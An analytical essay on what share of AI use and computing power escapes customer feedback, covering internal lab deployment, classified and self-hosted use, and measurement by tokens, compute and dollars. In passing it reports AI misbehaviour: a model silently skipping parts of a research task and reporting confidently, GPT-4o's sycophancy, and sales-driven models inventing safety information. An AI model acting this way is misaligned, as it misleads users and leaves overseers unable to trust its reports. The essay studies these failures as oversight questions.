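# How Much AI Use and Computing Power Lies Outside Customer Feedback

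## What customer feedback is and which AI use may escape it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer language models to the public and to businesses, and users can complain, switch to a rival or stop paying. Customer feedback is the pressure these actions put on a developer that can notice it and respond. It does not reach some AI use, such as when engineers inside a lab run models that nobody outside has seen, government agencies run models on classified networks, or people with suitable hardware download certain models and run them in private. The outside share is the fraction of all AI use, measured in a stated unit, that customer feedback does not reach.

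### The argument from commercial pressure

The number matters because of an argument about safety: AI that behaves badly does not sell, so developers who want to sell AI have to make it behave well. If that is right, ordinary commerce does a good part of the work of making AI safe, without anyone having to order it. The argument has three premises:

1. Bad behaviour makes an AI system less valuable to the person or firm using it.
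2. Customers notice, and take their business to whichever developer serves them better.
3. Developers who want to keep that business are able to find the fault and train it out.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, relies on the first premise. They expect people to stay in control of AI systems mainly because of market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." The second premise comes from Matthew Barnett's *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* (2024). He writes that companies usually cater to their customers, and those that don't lose out to companies that do. He thinks this has already shaped GPT-4 as a product and sees no strong reason for it to stop as AI becomes more general. He assumes the third premise, since his claim applies only if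 researchers solve the technical side of giving AI the values they intend.

There is some evidence that the pressure is real. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that his company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that businesses want to buy, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a survey of research on company practice, cites a 2024 study in which work on explaining AI decisions gained ground inside firms once customer demand for it became visible. It also cites companies that adopt ethical practices only where these suit the business. This is roughly what the argument predicts, but it isn't entirely reassuring.

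Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of the four companies they compare, was ahead of the others, while Cruise was shutting down and Uber had sold its unit after a notoriously lax approach to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between safety and success is causal. But by their own account, Cruise fell in large part because a regulator took away its licence, so it is hard to tell from this case how much customers would have achieved alone.

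The argument has problems even where there are many customers. People are bad at judging the safety of what they buy, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, and with products like social media they often can't trace a harm back to its cause. A paying customer may also want something that is bad for somebody else. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) tested AI models with sales goals in the standing instructions that a business gives to an AI assistant. Six of eight leading models failed catastrophically in 17 to 41% of scenarios, for instance by inventing safety information or dismissing serious health risks. One model, Claude Opus 4.5, had no such failures, so the problem is avoidable. The business is the customer in that set-up, and it might be happy with the resulting sales. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, considers a related objection to its own proposal,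 that consumers have kept using media built to hold their attention despite the known harms and may reward the same thing in AI.

Customer feedback also misses faults that nobody notices. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, predicts that developers will fairly quickly fix misbehaviour that is easy to notice and measure. It is more sceptical about work that is hard to check, where an AI can do a sloppy job and make it look good. A commenter on *Want to win the AGI race?* similarly distinguished safety problems that a company must solve to sell its product from more speculative ones that the market gives it little reason to work on.

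Customer feedback is also limited by how much AI use it reaches, because all three premises are about AI that a customer uses. Without a customer, there is nobody to notice a fault or leave. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Boaz Barak (2025), who works at OpenAI, says he thinks the world can cope with some badly behaved AI if the vast majority of the computing power spent on running models goes to AI that faithfully obeys responsible people, and if society does the work to give defenders an advantage over attackers. He expects obedient AI to dominate for "both commercial and cultural reasons". The commercial reason directly covers only the share of that computing power that customers judge. If that share is a third, something else has to account for the rest.

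Customer feedback can still indirectly improve AI use that it doesn't directly reach. A lab may use the same model internally that it sells, so a fault fixed because of customers is also fixed inside the lab. The outside share is therefore an upper limit on the use that commercial pressure leaves untouched, and the true figure could be much lower. How much lower depends on whether improvements carry over from the work customers see to the work they don't, which Redwood Research treats as an open question.

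### How a complaint changes a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in reply to a given text. Training adjusts these weights. In pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of an enormous body of text, and a program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update to the weights makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

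That document exists because of a fault that reached users, drew feedback and was corrected within a few days. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. Staff watched early usage and user reactions over the next two days. By Sunday the 27th they could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version first and paying users later on the 29th.

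OpenAI then made more lasting changes. It added tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks and committed to holding back a model for bad behaviour even when the usual measurements look fine. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company also said it was changing how it collects feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

Customer feedback had probably helped to cause the fault, so the episode is not a clear success for the commercial-pressure argument. The update introduced a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users before the launch, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway because the user data looked good. Customer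 feedback here includes both users' quick approval, which pushed the model the wrong way, and their considered reaction, which pushed it back.

Complaints and usage data were enough in this case, and OpenAI mentions no cancelled subscriptions. Lost revenue is less informative than usage data, because a developer can learn from a cancelled contract that a customer was unhappy but often little about why. Usage data show which answers people rated badly, which of two versions they preferred, and how often they came back. These data may become more important. Redwood Research thinks companies are likely to run reinforcement learning on real customer traffic, or on exercises based on it, and a bad experience could then change the model's weights without anyone complaining. Each of these channels needs a connection between user and developer, such as a contract, a record of the conversation, or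 a support address that somebody reads.

### Tokens, compute and access to models

Estimating how much AI use has such a connection requires counting AI use. The smallest common unit is the token, a piece of text averaging roughly three quarters of an English word. Models read and write in tokens, and developers usually bill business customers by the token. Running a trained model to produce tokens is called inference. Unlike training, inference leaves the model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning involves both, because the model has to write responses before they can be rated.

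Training and inference both use compute, which means computing work or the capacity to do it. The work is basically measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. Analysts also count chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), the chips themselves, or the dollars spent on them. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated speed. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second at the precision that language models commonly use. Real workloads achieve only a fraction of the rated speed, called the utilisation.

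A rough calculation connects these units. Producing one token takes about two operations for each weight that the model uses, so a model using 100 billion weights needs

2 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

An H100 at 20% utilisation performs 2 × 10^14 operations per second, so a model that needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token produces 1,000 tokens per second, or 3.6 million per chip-hour. Output would fall by half if utilisation halved, and to a tenth if the model were ten times the size. Outsiders rarely know a commercial model's size or the utilisation of its chips, so any conversion from chips to tokens is rough. The estimate of how much AI use lies outside customer feedback can also depend on whether use is measured in chips or tokens.

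Most customers use a model through an app or an API (application programming interface) and never handle its weights. An API lets a customer's own software send text to a model on the servers of the developer or a cloud partner and receive the reply. Either way, every request passes through a system that can count it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Running such a model on owned or rented hardware, without going through a model provider's API, is called self-hosting, and it does not itself send any usage data to the developer.

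### Three kinds of use that customers may never judge

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, including ones it has not released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the world's most advanced future systems to be used internally first. The Redwood essay describes a customer's experience of a failure that could also happen inside a lab. Given a small research project to reproduce a published experiment on language models and then try some variations, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts of the work and did not mention this in its report. In a lab, an engineer might leave an unreleased model to run a batch of training experiments overnight, read a confident summary in the morning, and build the next experiment on results that are partly missing. No customer would see this failure or be able to respond by leaving.

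The engineer can complain to a colleague who trains the model, and that might work faster than anything a customer could do. Labs also need reliable AI for their own research, which is a serious reason to think that problems in internal use get corrected. But this pressure differs from customer feedback because it depends on what the lab itself wants and notices. Redwood Research worries that a lab could fix the problem for research tasks that are easy to check and leave hard-to-check safety research about as bad as before.

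Barak worries about a lab that keeps its best models to itself and uses them to train their successors. He compares such models to the vipers of Brazil's Snake Island, which evolved without contact with the outside world. He argues that no amount of internal testing can capture what real-world use reveals, and gives GPT-4o's sycophancy as an example. He hopes competition will stop labs from withholding their models, because if two labs have equally good models, the one that releases its model gains customers and resources. A lab far ahead of its rivals would have less reason to release anything. Barnett likewise grants that a concentrated industry, or a government takeover of AI development, would weaken his case.

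Some government use may escape customer feedback because it is secret. Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency works on a network with no internet connection. A model summarises intercepted messages for her and leaves out a "probably" that was in one of them. She corrects the mistake by hand, but she can't send the conversation to the developer because it is secret, and the developer's staff can't access the records. The agency could decline to renew its contract, but the developer would learn very little from that about what went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, citing its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Even if a government's complaints reached the developer, the government might ask for things that the public would not. Barak doubts that any government would willingly deploy an AI that leaks evidence of illegal spying or refuses an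 order to launch a nuclear weapon, and he points out that people in such positions have protected humanity in the past by disobeying.

In a more ordinary case of self-hosting, a medical practice runs a downloaded open-weight model on a machine in its office, so that patient records never leave the building, and uses it to draft letters to patients. A doctor finds an invented dosage in a draft, deletes the model and downloads a different one. The first model's developer loses no revenue, because it never charged for the model, and it has no record of the letter or the deletion. If the developer later fixes the fault in a new version, practices still running the old copy will have the fault until they replace it. Some arrangements are harder to classify, such as a cloud company that runs an open-weight model for paying clients.

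### Why no official statistic exists

No statistical office publishes the share of AI use and computing power that lies outside customer feedback. Economic statistics and company accounts mostly record transactions, and much of this use involves none. A lab records a sale when a customer buys a million tokens, but when its own agents use that many, it has only a cost, which goes into the research budget with salaries and training runs. Ordinary financial reporting does not require a company to disclose how many tokens it used itself or how it divided its chips between research and customers, and the company may well prefer to keep this from its rivals.

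Government agencies have their own reasons not to discuss classified systems, and for self-hosted models there may be no usage records to disclose. Download counts don't measure how much a model is used, since one copy may run continuously for a year on a thousand chips while another is never opened. Chipmakers know what they shipped and cloud companies know what they rented out, but you can't tell from either figure whose tokens the chips produced.

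## Where the line falls: hard cases

A bank that pays for an AI model, finds it unreliable and moves to a rival is giving customer feedback. A lab that runs an unreleased model overnight on its own experiments gets none. A good deal of AI use is less clear-cut than either, and sorting it takes a test. For commercial pressure to work on a particular use, four conditions have to hold:

1. Independence: the user does not work for the developer.
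2. Observation: the user can see the behaviour that matters.
3. Exit: the user, or whoever decides for the user, can leave or refuse.
4. Signal: the user's reaction reaches whoever trains the model.

A use can fail one of these four conditions and meet the other three. The medical practice with a downloaded model is independent, reads the drafts and can delete the model, but its reaction never reaches the developer. A lab engineer's reaction reaches the developer within minutes, but the engineer is an employee and so isn't independent. A use can also meet a condition only partly. For example, a lawyer can observe an invented citation only if she looks it up.

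The outside share is a matter of degree, but the four conditions have different effects, so a score out of four for each use would be misleading. Observation and signal are both necessary, since someone must see and report a fault before anyone can fix it. Exit and independence mostly affect how seriously a developer takes the report. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, apparently without needing a wave of cancellations.

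Free chatbot users do fairly well on this test. They pay nothing, but they are independent, they can leave in a minute, and their ratings can feed into training. They do less well at telling the developer what went wrong. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes Anthropic as saying that an earlier set of faults was hard to investigate because its privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users have not reported as feedback. A free user who notices a mistake and closes the tab may leave no trace except a slight dip in usage.

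### Are lab staff customers?

An Anthropic engineer who uses Claude Code, the company's coding tool, meets every criterion except independence. Some people at Anthropic would say this hardly matters, because staff are the product's most demanding users and can fix whatever annoys them.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of the Claude Code team says that her colleagues use their own products every day. When a product can't do something they want, they change it instead of finding a way around it. New features go to everyone at Anthropic and to some early customers before the public gets them, and a feature must reach a set number of active users and a set level of retention inside the company before it ships. If too many staff stop using a feature, it doesn't ship, so their exit affects the product before most customers have seen the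 feature.

Staff also seem to have chosen to use the tool. According to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), engineers flocked to Claude Code for months while it was still internal, and Dario Amodei asked its creator whether he was forcing people to use it.

The argument also applies to unreleased models. Cloud Native Now's *How Anthropic Dogfoods On Claude Code* reports that the internal tool runs on the latest research versions of the model, so the team gets direct feedback on changes in behaviour during development. An engineer who dislikes a new version can presumably go back to the old one.

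The reply is that staff may miss or tolerate faults that customers would punish, and in spring 2026 Anthropic supplied a good example. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before answering, to cut delays. Its own tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence for a large gain in speed. Users said the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
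- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, after weeks of internal testing had turned up no problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the instruction went on 20 April.

At first, neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the problems customers were reporting. This was partly because many staff were using a version for testing new features, not the one customers had. An experiment running only on internal servers also made the discarded-reasoning bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic says that feedback and reproducible examples from users allowed it to find the faults. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit of 6,852 session files by one outside user, Stella Laurenzo, which found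 that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything she found, but the symptoms broadly match.

Staff missed two of these faults. Anthropic chose the lower reasoning default knowingly, because it thought the trade-off was worth making, but customers disagreed. Anthropic's main remedy, having more staff use the public version, should help catch bugs but will do less where staff and customers want different things.

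A Redwood Research essay contains a broader version of the reply. Its author argues that employees of AI companies are especially likely to believe that current models are well aligned, meaning that the models really try to do what they are supposed to do. He finds Anthropic's models much worse behaved than the company's reports suggest, and attributes part of the gap to Anthropic fitting its models too closely to its metrics and to its staff's experience of using them. He acknowledges that his work is unusual, with long autonomous runs on tasks that are hard to check, and that staff impressions are probably harder to overfit to than test scores.

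Staff also don't pay for the tokens they use. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI has an internal leaderboard of token use, and that the top user went through 210 billion tokens in one week in March. That work may have been excellent, but heavy use is weak evidence that a model is good when the user pays nothing and may gain status from it.

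The objection is strongest for released products, because staff and customers use roughly the same model, customers catch some of the problems staff miss, and staff can act quickly on what customers find. It is weaker for unreleased models, which have no customers to catch problems. The Claude Code episode is only indirect evidence about unreleased models, because the faults were in the software around the model and Anthropic says its API was unaffected. Still, if staff can overlook a forgetful coding tool for two weeks, they could plausibly overlook subtler misbehaviour for longer.

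### Employees who have to use a tool

An employee whose manager expects her to use AI is independent of the developer but can't easily refuse. She may not care about the output either. Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes a Microsoft engineer who inflates his token count to avoid looking like he uses too little AI. He asks the model questions the documentation already answers, and has it build prototypes of features he doesn't intend to work on. At Salesforce, a widget showed engineers their own spending beside a minimum expected level, at one point $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, another coding tool. Some responded by asking for products unrelated to their jobs.

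Their employers can leave, however, and some have. *Inference is Accelerating* (Vickery and Sarracino, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Activant, reports that Uber used up its annual budget for AI coding by April and then capped each engineer at $1,500 a month per tool. Microsoft cancelled most of its internal Claude Code licences and sent thousands of employees to its own product. Employers also decide when engineers can start using a tool. As Orosz noted, Amazon's engineers got permission to use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex only around May 2026. It therefore makes sense to judge exit by whoever can cancel the contract, and the resulting feedback is mostly about cost.

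Meta is the most quoted example. In early April 2026 The Information described an internal Meta leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which covered more than 85,000 employees and ranked the top 250. The Information's *Tokenminimizing*, published on 12 June, says a copy of the dashboard showed 60.2 trillion tokens in a 30-day period, or about 24 million per employee per day. It says usage "later climbed" to 73.7 trillion before the leaderboard came down, but gives no period for that figure. The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* gives the period as just over 30 days, and Vickery and Sarracino as within 30 days, though both rely on The Information. The original reporting therefore doesn't fully support the usual claim that Meta's staff used 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days on a rival's model, and 60.2 trillion is the firmer number.

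The "rival's model" part is also uncertain. Meta's engineers used Claude heavily for coding, and the leaderboard's name suggests this too, but staff also had Meta's own models and tools from OpenAI and Google. The Information does not divide the total between them. The split greatly affects the outside share, because an independent customer buys Claude tokens, while tokens from Meta's own models are internal deployment.

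Even the Claude tokens are a poor guide to what customers think. Engineers at Meta told Orosz that many colleagues ran an agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result. Nobody is likely to check that output for faults. One engineer suspected that Meta really wanted the records to train its own coding model.

Meta eventually behaved like a customer. It told staff that it was on course to spend billions of dollars on internal AI use in 2026, announced plans for budgets, and began steering staff towards its own coding assistant. The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) reports that Meta also restricted Claude Code and Codex in its applied AI division because it feared accidentally training its own tools on a rival's output. Anthropic could lose a lot of revenue from decisions like these even if nothing was wrong with Claude's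 work.

### When another company is in between

Companies such as Fireworks host open-weight models for paying clients, so users don't have to run them on their own hardware. Fireworks says it processes more than 25 trillion tokens a day, so it would handle Meta's 60.2 trillion in about two and a half days. Suppose a client finds that a hosted model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek invents figures in financial summaries. The client complains to Fireworks, which can repair a fault in its servers or offer a different model. But DeepSeek may never hear about the complaint, even though the client has independence, observation and exit.

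Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on one's own examples, is a hard case. Vickery and Sarracino cite Fireworks' figure that models fine-tuned by customers account for at least 95% of its tokens. These customers can train out some faults themselves, which may work better than complaining. But each has to do so separately, and the developer's next version may well have the same faults.

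A cloud company that sells another firm's closed model is a milder case. A business that buys Claude through Amazon complains to Amazon first, and Anthropic may never see the conversation that went wrong. But Anthropic earns money from the sale and only Anthropic can retrain the model, so both companies have a reason to make sure the complaint reaches Anthropic. Since March 2026 Microsoft has offered Fireworks' service through its own cloud, so a complaint about an open-weight model there might have to pass through both companies to reach the developer, which neither necessarily pays.

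### Ministries and advertisers

A ministry that buys an ordinary subscription to draft letters is a customer. Its staff can see the drafts, report bad ones and let the subscription lapse, although public purchasing rules may make that slow. Government use falls outside customer feedback when secrecy keeps that feedback from reaching the supplier, and who pays makes little difference.

An advertising recommender, the AI system that decides which adverts appear in a social media feed, is harder to classify because it isn't obvious who the user is. The person scrolling did not choose the system, can't see how it ranked the adverts, and can avoid it only by giving up the app. Her clicks reach the training process almost at once, but clicking an advert is hardly a judgment of the recommender. The advertiser chose to pay, can watch its sales, and can spend its money elsewhere. If the advertiser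 is the customer, the recommender meets all four conditions.

Meeting the four conditions shows only that some customer can push back, and that customer may not mind harm to other people, as with the sales assistants in *The Missing Red Line*. Token counts also leave out recommenders, which produce rankings instead of text but can use a large share of a company's chips.

### A narrow and a broad definition

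An estimate has to count each use as either inside or outside customer feedback. The narrow definition of outside use treats staff as customers when the product is public, and counts a host's knowledge of complaints as the developer's. The broad definition does neither, and it also includes text that a lab generates only to train or test models, such as attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, which no customer sees. Under both definitions, partly passing a test counts as passing, and the exit test applies to whoever can cancel. Tokens that employees use for show should fail the observation test, but nobody records them separately, so they stay with the rest of the employer's use.

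| Use | Weakest condition | Outside under the narrow definition? | Outside under the broad definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | | Yes, if someone relies on the output and either no independent customer uses the same model or no supplier learns how it behaved | Yes, if the use fails any of the four conditions outright, with signal judged by whether it reaches the original developer |
| Lab engineer, released product | Independence | No | Yes |
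| Lab engineer, unreleased model | Independence | Yes | Yes |
| Text generated only to train or test models | Independence | No | Yes |
| Free chatbot user | Signal | No | No |
| Employee told to use a tool | Exit | No | No |
| Meta staff, a rival's model | Observation | No | No |
| Meta staff, Meta's own model | Independence | Only if unreleased | Yes |
| Open-weight model from a paid host | Signal | No | Yes |
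| Self-hosted open-weight model | Signal | Yes | Yes |
| Closed model sold through a cloud company | Signal | No | No |
| Ministry with an ordinary subscription | Exit | No | No |
| Agency on a classified network | Signal | Yes | Yes |
| Advertising recommender, advertiser as customer | Observation | No | No |

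## Counting tokens, compute, revenue or consequential decisions

Once every use counts as inside or outside customer feedback, the outside share is a fraction:

outside share = outside use ÷ all use

The use outside customer feedback and the total must be measured in the same unit, and the choice of unit can change the answer completely. In an invented world, three groups use AI on a given day. Customers use a model with 100 billion weights and pay $2 per million tokens. Lab staff use an unreleased model with a trillion weights. Hobbyists and small firms run a free model with 10 billion weights on their own machines. The lab staff and the self-hosters are outside customer feedback under both the narrow and the broad definition. In this example, a consequential decision is an AI action that takes effect without a person checking it and would cost more than $1 million to undo.

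| Unit | Customers | Lab staff | Self-hosters | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (trillions) | 70 | 10 | 20 | 30% |
| Compute (10^24 FLOP) | 14 | 20 | 0.4 | 59% |
| Revenue ($ millions) | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Consequential decisions | 100 | 850 | 50 | 90% |

Each of these shares is valid for a different question. Revenue measures how much money developers would lose if users left, and the outside users here pay them nothing. Boaz Barak's argument about obedient AI uses compute. Tokens measure how much text models read and write without a customer to judge it. Consequential decisions probably come closest to what people worried about safety want to know, but they are by far the hardest to count.

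### What a token total includes

A model reads input tokens and writes output tokens. Many models also write reasoning tokens, which are rough working before the answer, and customers usually pay for these as output even when they can't see them. Cached tokens are input that the model read in an earlier request. The server keeps the intermediate results and reuses them, which takes far less computation than reading the text again.

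Cached tokens matter a lot for agents, which work in many steps and usually resend the whole record so far to the model at each one. Suppose a coding agent starts with 20,000 tokens of code and takes 50 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens. Counting each piece of text once gives 70,000 tokens, but including cached tokens gives about 2.2 million, more than 30 times as many. If lab staff rely on agents more than customers do, including cached tokens will raise the share of use that lies outside customer feedback.

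Even without caching, agents use far more tokens than chatbots. *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape*, a Jamestown Foundation briefing, cites a China CITIC Bank estimate that one agent task uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot session.

Tokens also differ in how much compute they need. At two operations per weight, each token from the invented lab's unreleased model needs a hundred times the arithmetic of a token from the self-hosters' model. That is why the self-hosters have 20% of the tokens in the table but about 1% of the compute.

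Published totals differ in what they cover. In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month "across our surfaces", up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier. He did not say how many of these were cached. Google's model APIs were processing roughly 19 billion tokens a minute, about a quarter of the total. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) describes the API figure as direct use by customers, so it is a much better measure of customer use than the total. The API figure had reached nearly 32 billion a minute by October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

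Pichai also said that Google's AI developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day internally, up from half a trillion in March. That is about 10% of internal and API traffic combined, or about 3% of the 3.2 quadrillion, assuming that total includes internal use. Neither percentage measures the share of Google's AI use that lies outside customer feedback, because the internal figure covers only developer tools and includes some tokens from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released on the day of the speech. Under the narrow definition, staff use of that model moved from outside to inside customer feedback that day, even if the engineers' work stayed the same.

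China's figures are larger and cover a whole country. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports an official survey that found daily use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end. By March 2026 it had passed 140 trillion. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives a daily figure of over 500 trillion for June and describes it as total processing by models, which could include a lab's internal work. But Fortune reports that Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, calls tokens a "settlement unit" between technology suppliers and commercial demand. If the figure counts only tokens that someone pays for, it would leave out nearly all the use that customer feedback misses.

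The Chinese figures also don't fit together well. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) appeared in September. But if daily use was 100 trillion tokens through the end of June and 500 trillion after that, with no further growth, the total for the year would be 110 quadrillion. Either the projection was out of date when it appeared or it counts something narrower.

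Individual Chinese companies publish token totals too. The chairman of China Telecom, a state-owned operator, told a conference that the company handled over 120 trillion tokens in October 2026 (Yang Hui, *National Business Daily*, 2026).

| Total | Date | Trillions of tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2026 | over 107 |
| Google, model APIs | May 2026 | about 27 |
| Google, model APIs | October 2026 | nearly 46 |
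| Google, internal developer tools | May 2026 | over 3 |
| China, whole country | March 2026 | over 140 |
| China, whole country | June 2026 | over 500 |
| China Telecom | October 2026 | about 4 |

Adding these up would not give a world total. The dates differ, some of the totals overlap, and a cloud company and the developer whose model it sells could both count the same token.

The Decoder objects to such totals more generally. It argued that an earlier Google figure of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of real use or practical value. I think this is right about the totals, but the objection doesn't necessarily apply to a share. If longer reasoning doubles the tokens both inside and outside customer feedback, the share stays the same. It becomes misleading when tokens per task grow faster on one side than the other.

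### Arithmetic, chip time and money

The internal share of compute depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours, FLOP or dollars. Suppose a lab's internal agents and its customers each occupy 50,000 chips. Internal jobs can wait, so the lab runs many of them together and gets 40% of the chips' rated speed. Customers want quick replies and use the service less at night, so their chips average 10%. Because of this difference in utilisation, the internal share is 50% in chip-hours but 80% in FLOP. If the customers' chips are newer and cost twice as much to rent, the internal share is 33% in dollars.

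Of the three units, FLOP best measures how much computation takes place, and chip-hours best measure how much capacity a lab has committed. Company accounts are in dollars. An idle chip waiting for customers adds no FLOP but counts fully in chip-hours and dollars.

The share also depends on the denominator. Pre-training takes a great deal of compute but doesn't involve anyone using the finished model. Dividing by all of a lab's compute therefore gives a share of its capacity, while dividing by inference compute gives a share of AI use. Barak's claim is about AI use, but figures for how labs split their spending are often about total capacity.

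### Pricing use that nobody buys

Internal and self-hosted use bring in no revenue, so anyone who wants to include them in a dollar figure has to assign them a price.

The simplest method is to multiply tokens by the developer's public list price, as OpenAI did for its own researchers in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, reports typical use of around $600 a day, with some researchers above $7,000. EETOP (2026), a Chinese electronics site, adds that the $600 was a median for mid-August, up from $162 in July, and that the $7,000 was the 90th percentile. It also notes that these figures are not OpenAI's actual internal costs.

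Internal use can instead be valued at the cost of the chips that run it. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, an H100 producing 3.6 million tokens an hour makes a million tokens for 83 cents. If the developer's list price is $5 per million tokens, valuing the same internal work at list price gives a figure six times as large as valuing it at cost.

Cost is a better measure than list price of what a lab spends on internal use. If chips are so scarce that each internal job displaces a paying customer, list price can better measure what the lab gives up. But it overvalues jobs that staff run only because they don't have to pay. An unreleased model has no list price, so an analyst has to use the price of the nearest released model. For a self-hosted model, the analyst can use what a hosting company charges for the same weights, or what the owner pays for hardware and electricity.

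An analyst should use the same method for the numerator and the denominator. Valuing internal use at cost and customer use at the price paid makes the outside share look too small, because the price may include a large profit margin and the cost includes none. In the invented world, valuing the outside use at list prices of $12 per million tokens for the unreleased model and 20 cents for the self-hosted one would give $124 million, raising the outside share in dollars from zero to 47%.

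Real traffic shows a similar gap between tokens and dollars. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many competing models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had 32% of the gateway's tokens and 61% of the spending. The four open-weight labs in the index together had 29% of the tokens and just under 4% of the spending. DeepSeek, one of the four, had 22.6% of the tokens. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that a month earlier DeepSeek had 17% of the tokens and near 1% of the spending.

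Vercel estimates "spend" by valuing every request at list price, because some teams pay the developers directly. The figure therefore does not reflect any discounts.

All of this traffic comes from customers, so it can't be used to measure the outside share, but it does give a realistic idea of how much the choice of unit matters. If June's open-weight tokens had run on their users' own machines, the outside share of the same work would have been 29% in tokens and under 4% in dollars.

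The average price of a token also changes quickly. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) found that Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other labs in July, up from 3.4 times in June. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, the most used model on the gateway, cost a sixteenth of the overall average. The average price fell by 13.6% in one month, entirely because companies sent more of their work to cheaper models. Open-weight labs rose to 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) puts their token share at 62% on 22 August. Converting August's tokens into dollars at June's average price could therefore produce a large error.

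### Weighting use by what it can change

The argument for weighting each use of AI by what it can change is that a use with large consequences may take few tokens. Suppose a model inside a lab rewrites 200 lines of the code that trains its successor. The edit might take fewer tokens than a customer uses to plan a holiday, and so count for less in a token total, but a subtle fault in those lines could affect every conversation the next model has.

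The arithmetic is easy. If outside use has a share s of all tokens, and an average outside token matters k times as much as an average customer token, then

weighted share = ks ÷ (ks + 1 − s).

With s at 5%, a weight k of 10 gives a share of 34%, and a weight of 100 gives 84%. There is no agreed value for k, so an analyst can get almost any answer by choosing one. This is a serious objection that more data on tokens would not remove.

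People can also use the formula without agreeing on an exact weight. The weighted share reaches half when k equals (1 − s) ÷ s, which is 19 for a token share of 5%. At that share, someone who believes that most of what matters happens outside customer feedback has to argue only that an average outside token matters more than 19 times as much as a customer's.

The average could still mislead, because much of the work Google's engineers do with AI is presumably ordinary product code, while some customers let agents handle payments or patient records. A good method would weight each action individually, wherever it happens, which requires knowing what the action was.

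Vercel (2026) roughly sorts AI use by stakes, labeling coding agents, back-office agents and app generation as high-stakes because mistakes there are costly. Anthropic received at least 72% of June spending in each of these categories. Vercel also treats a use case's share of spending as a sign of how costly a wrong answer is. Back-office agents had 5% of June's tokens and 14% of the spending, so on this reading their tokens matter nearly three times as much as the average token.

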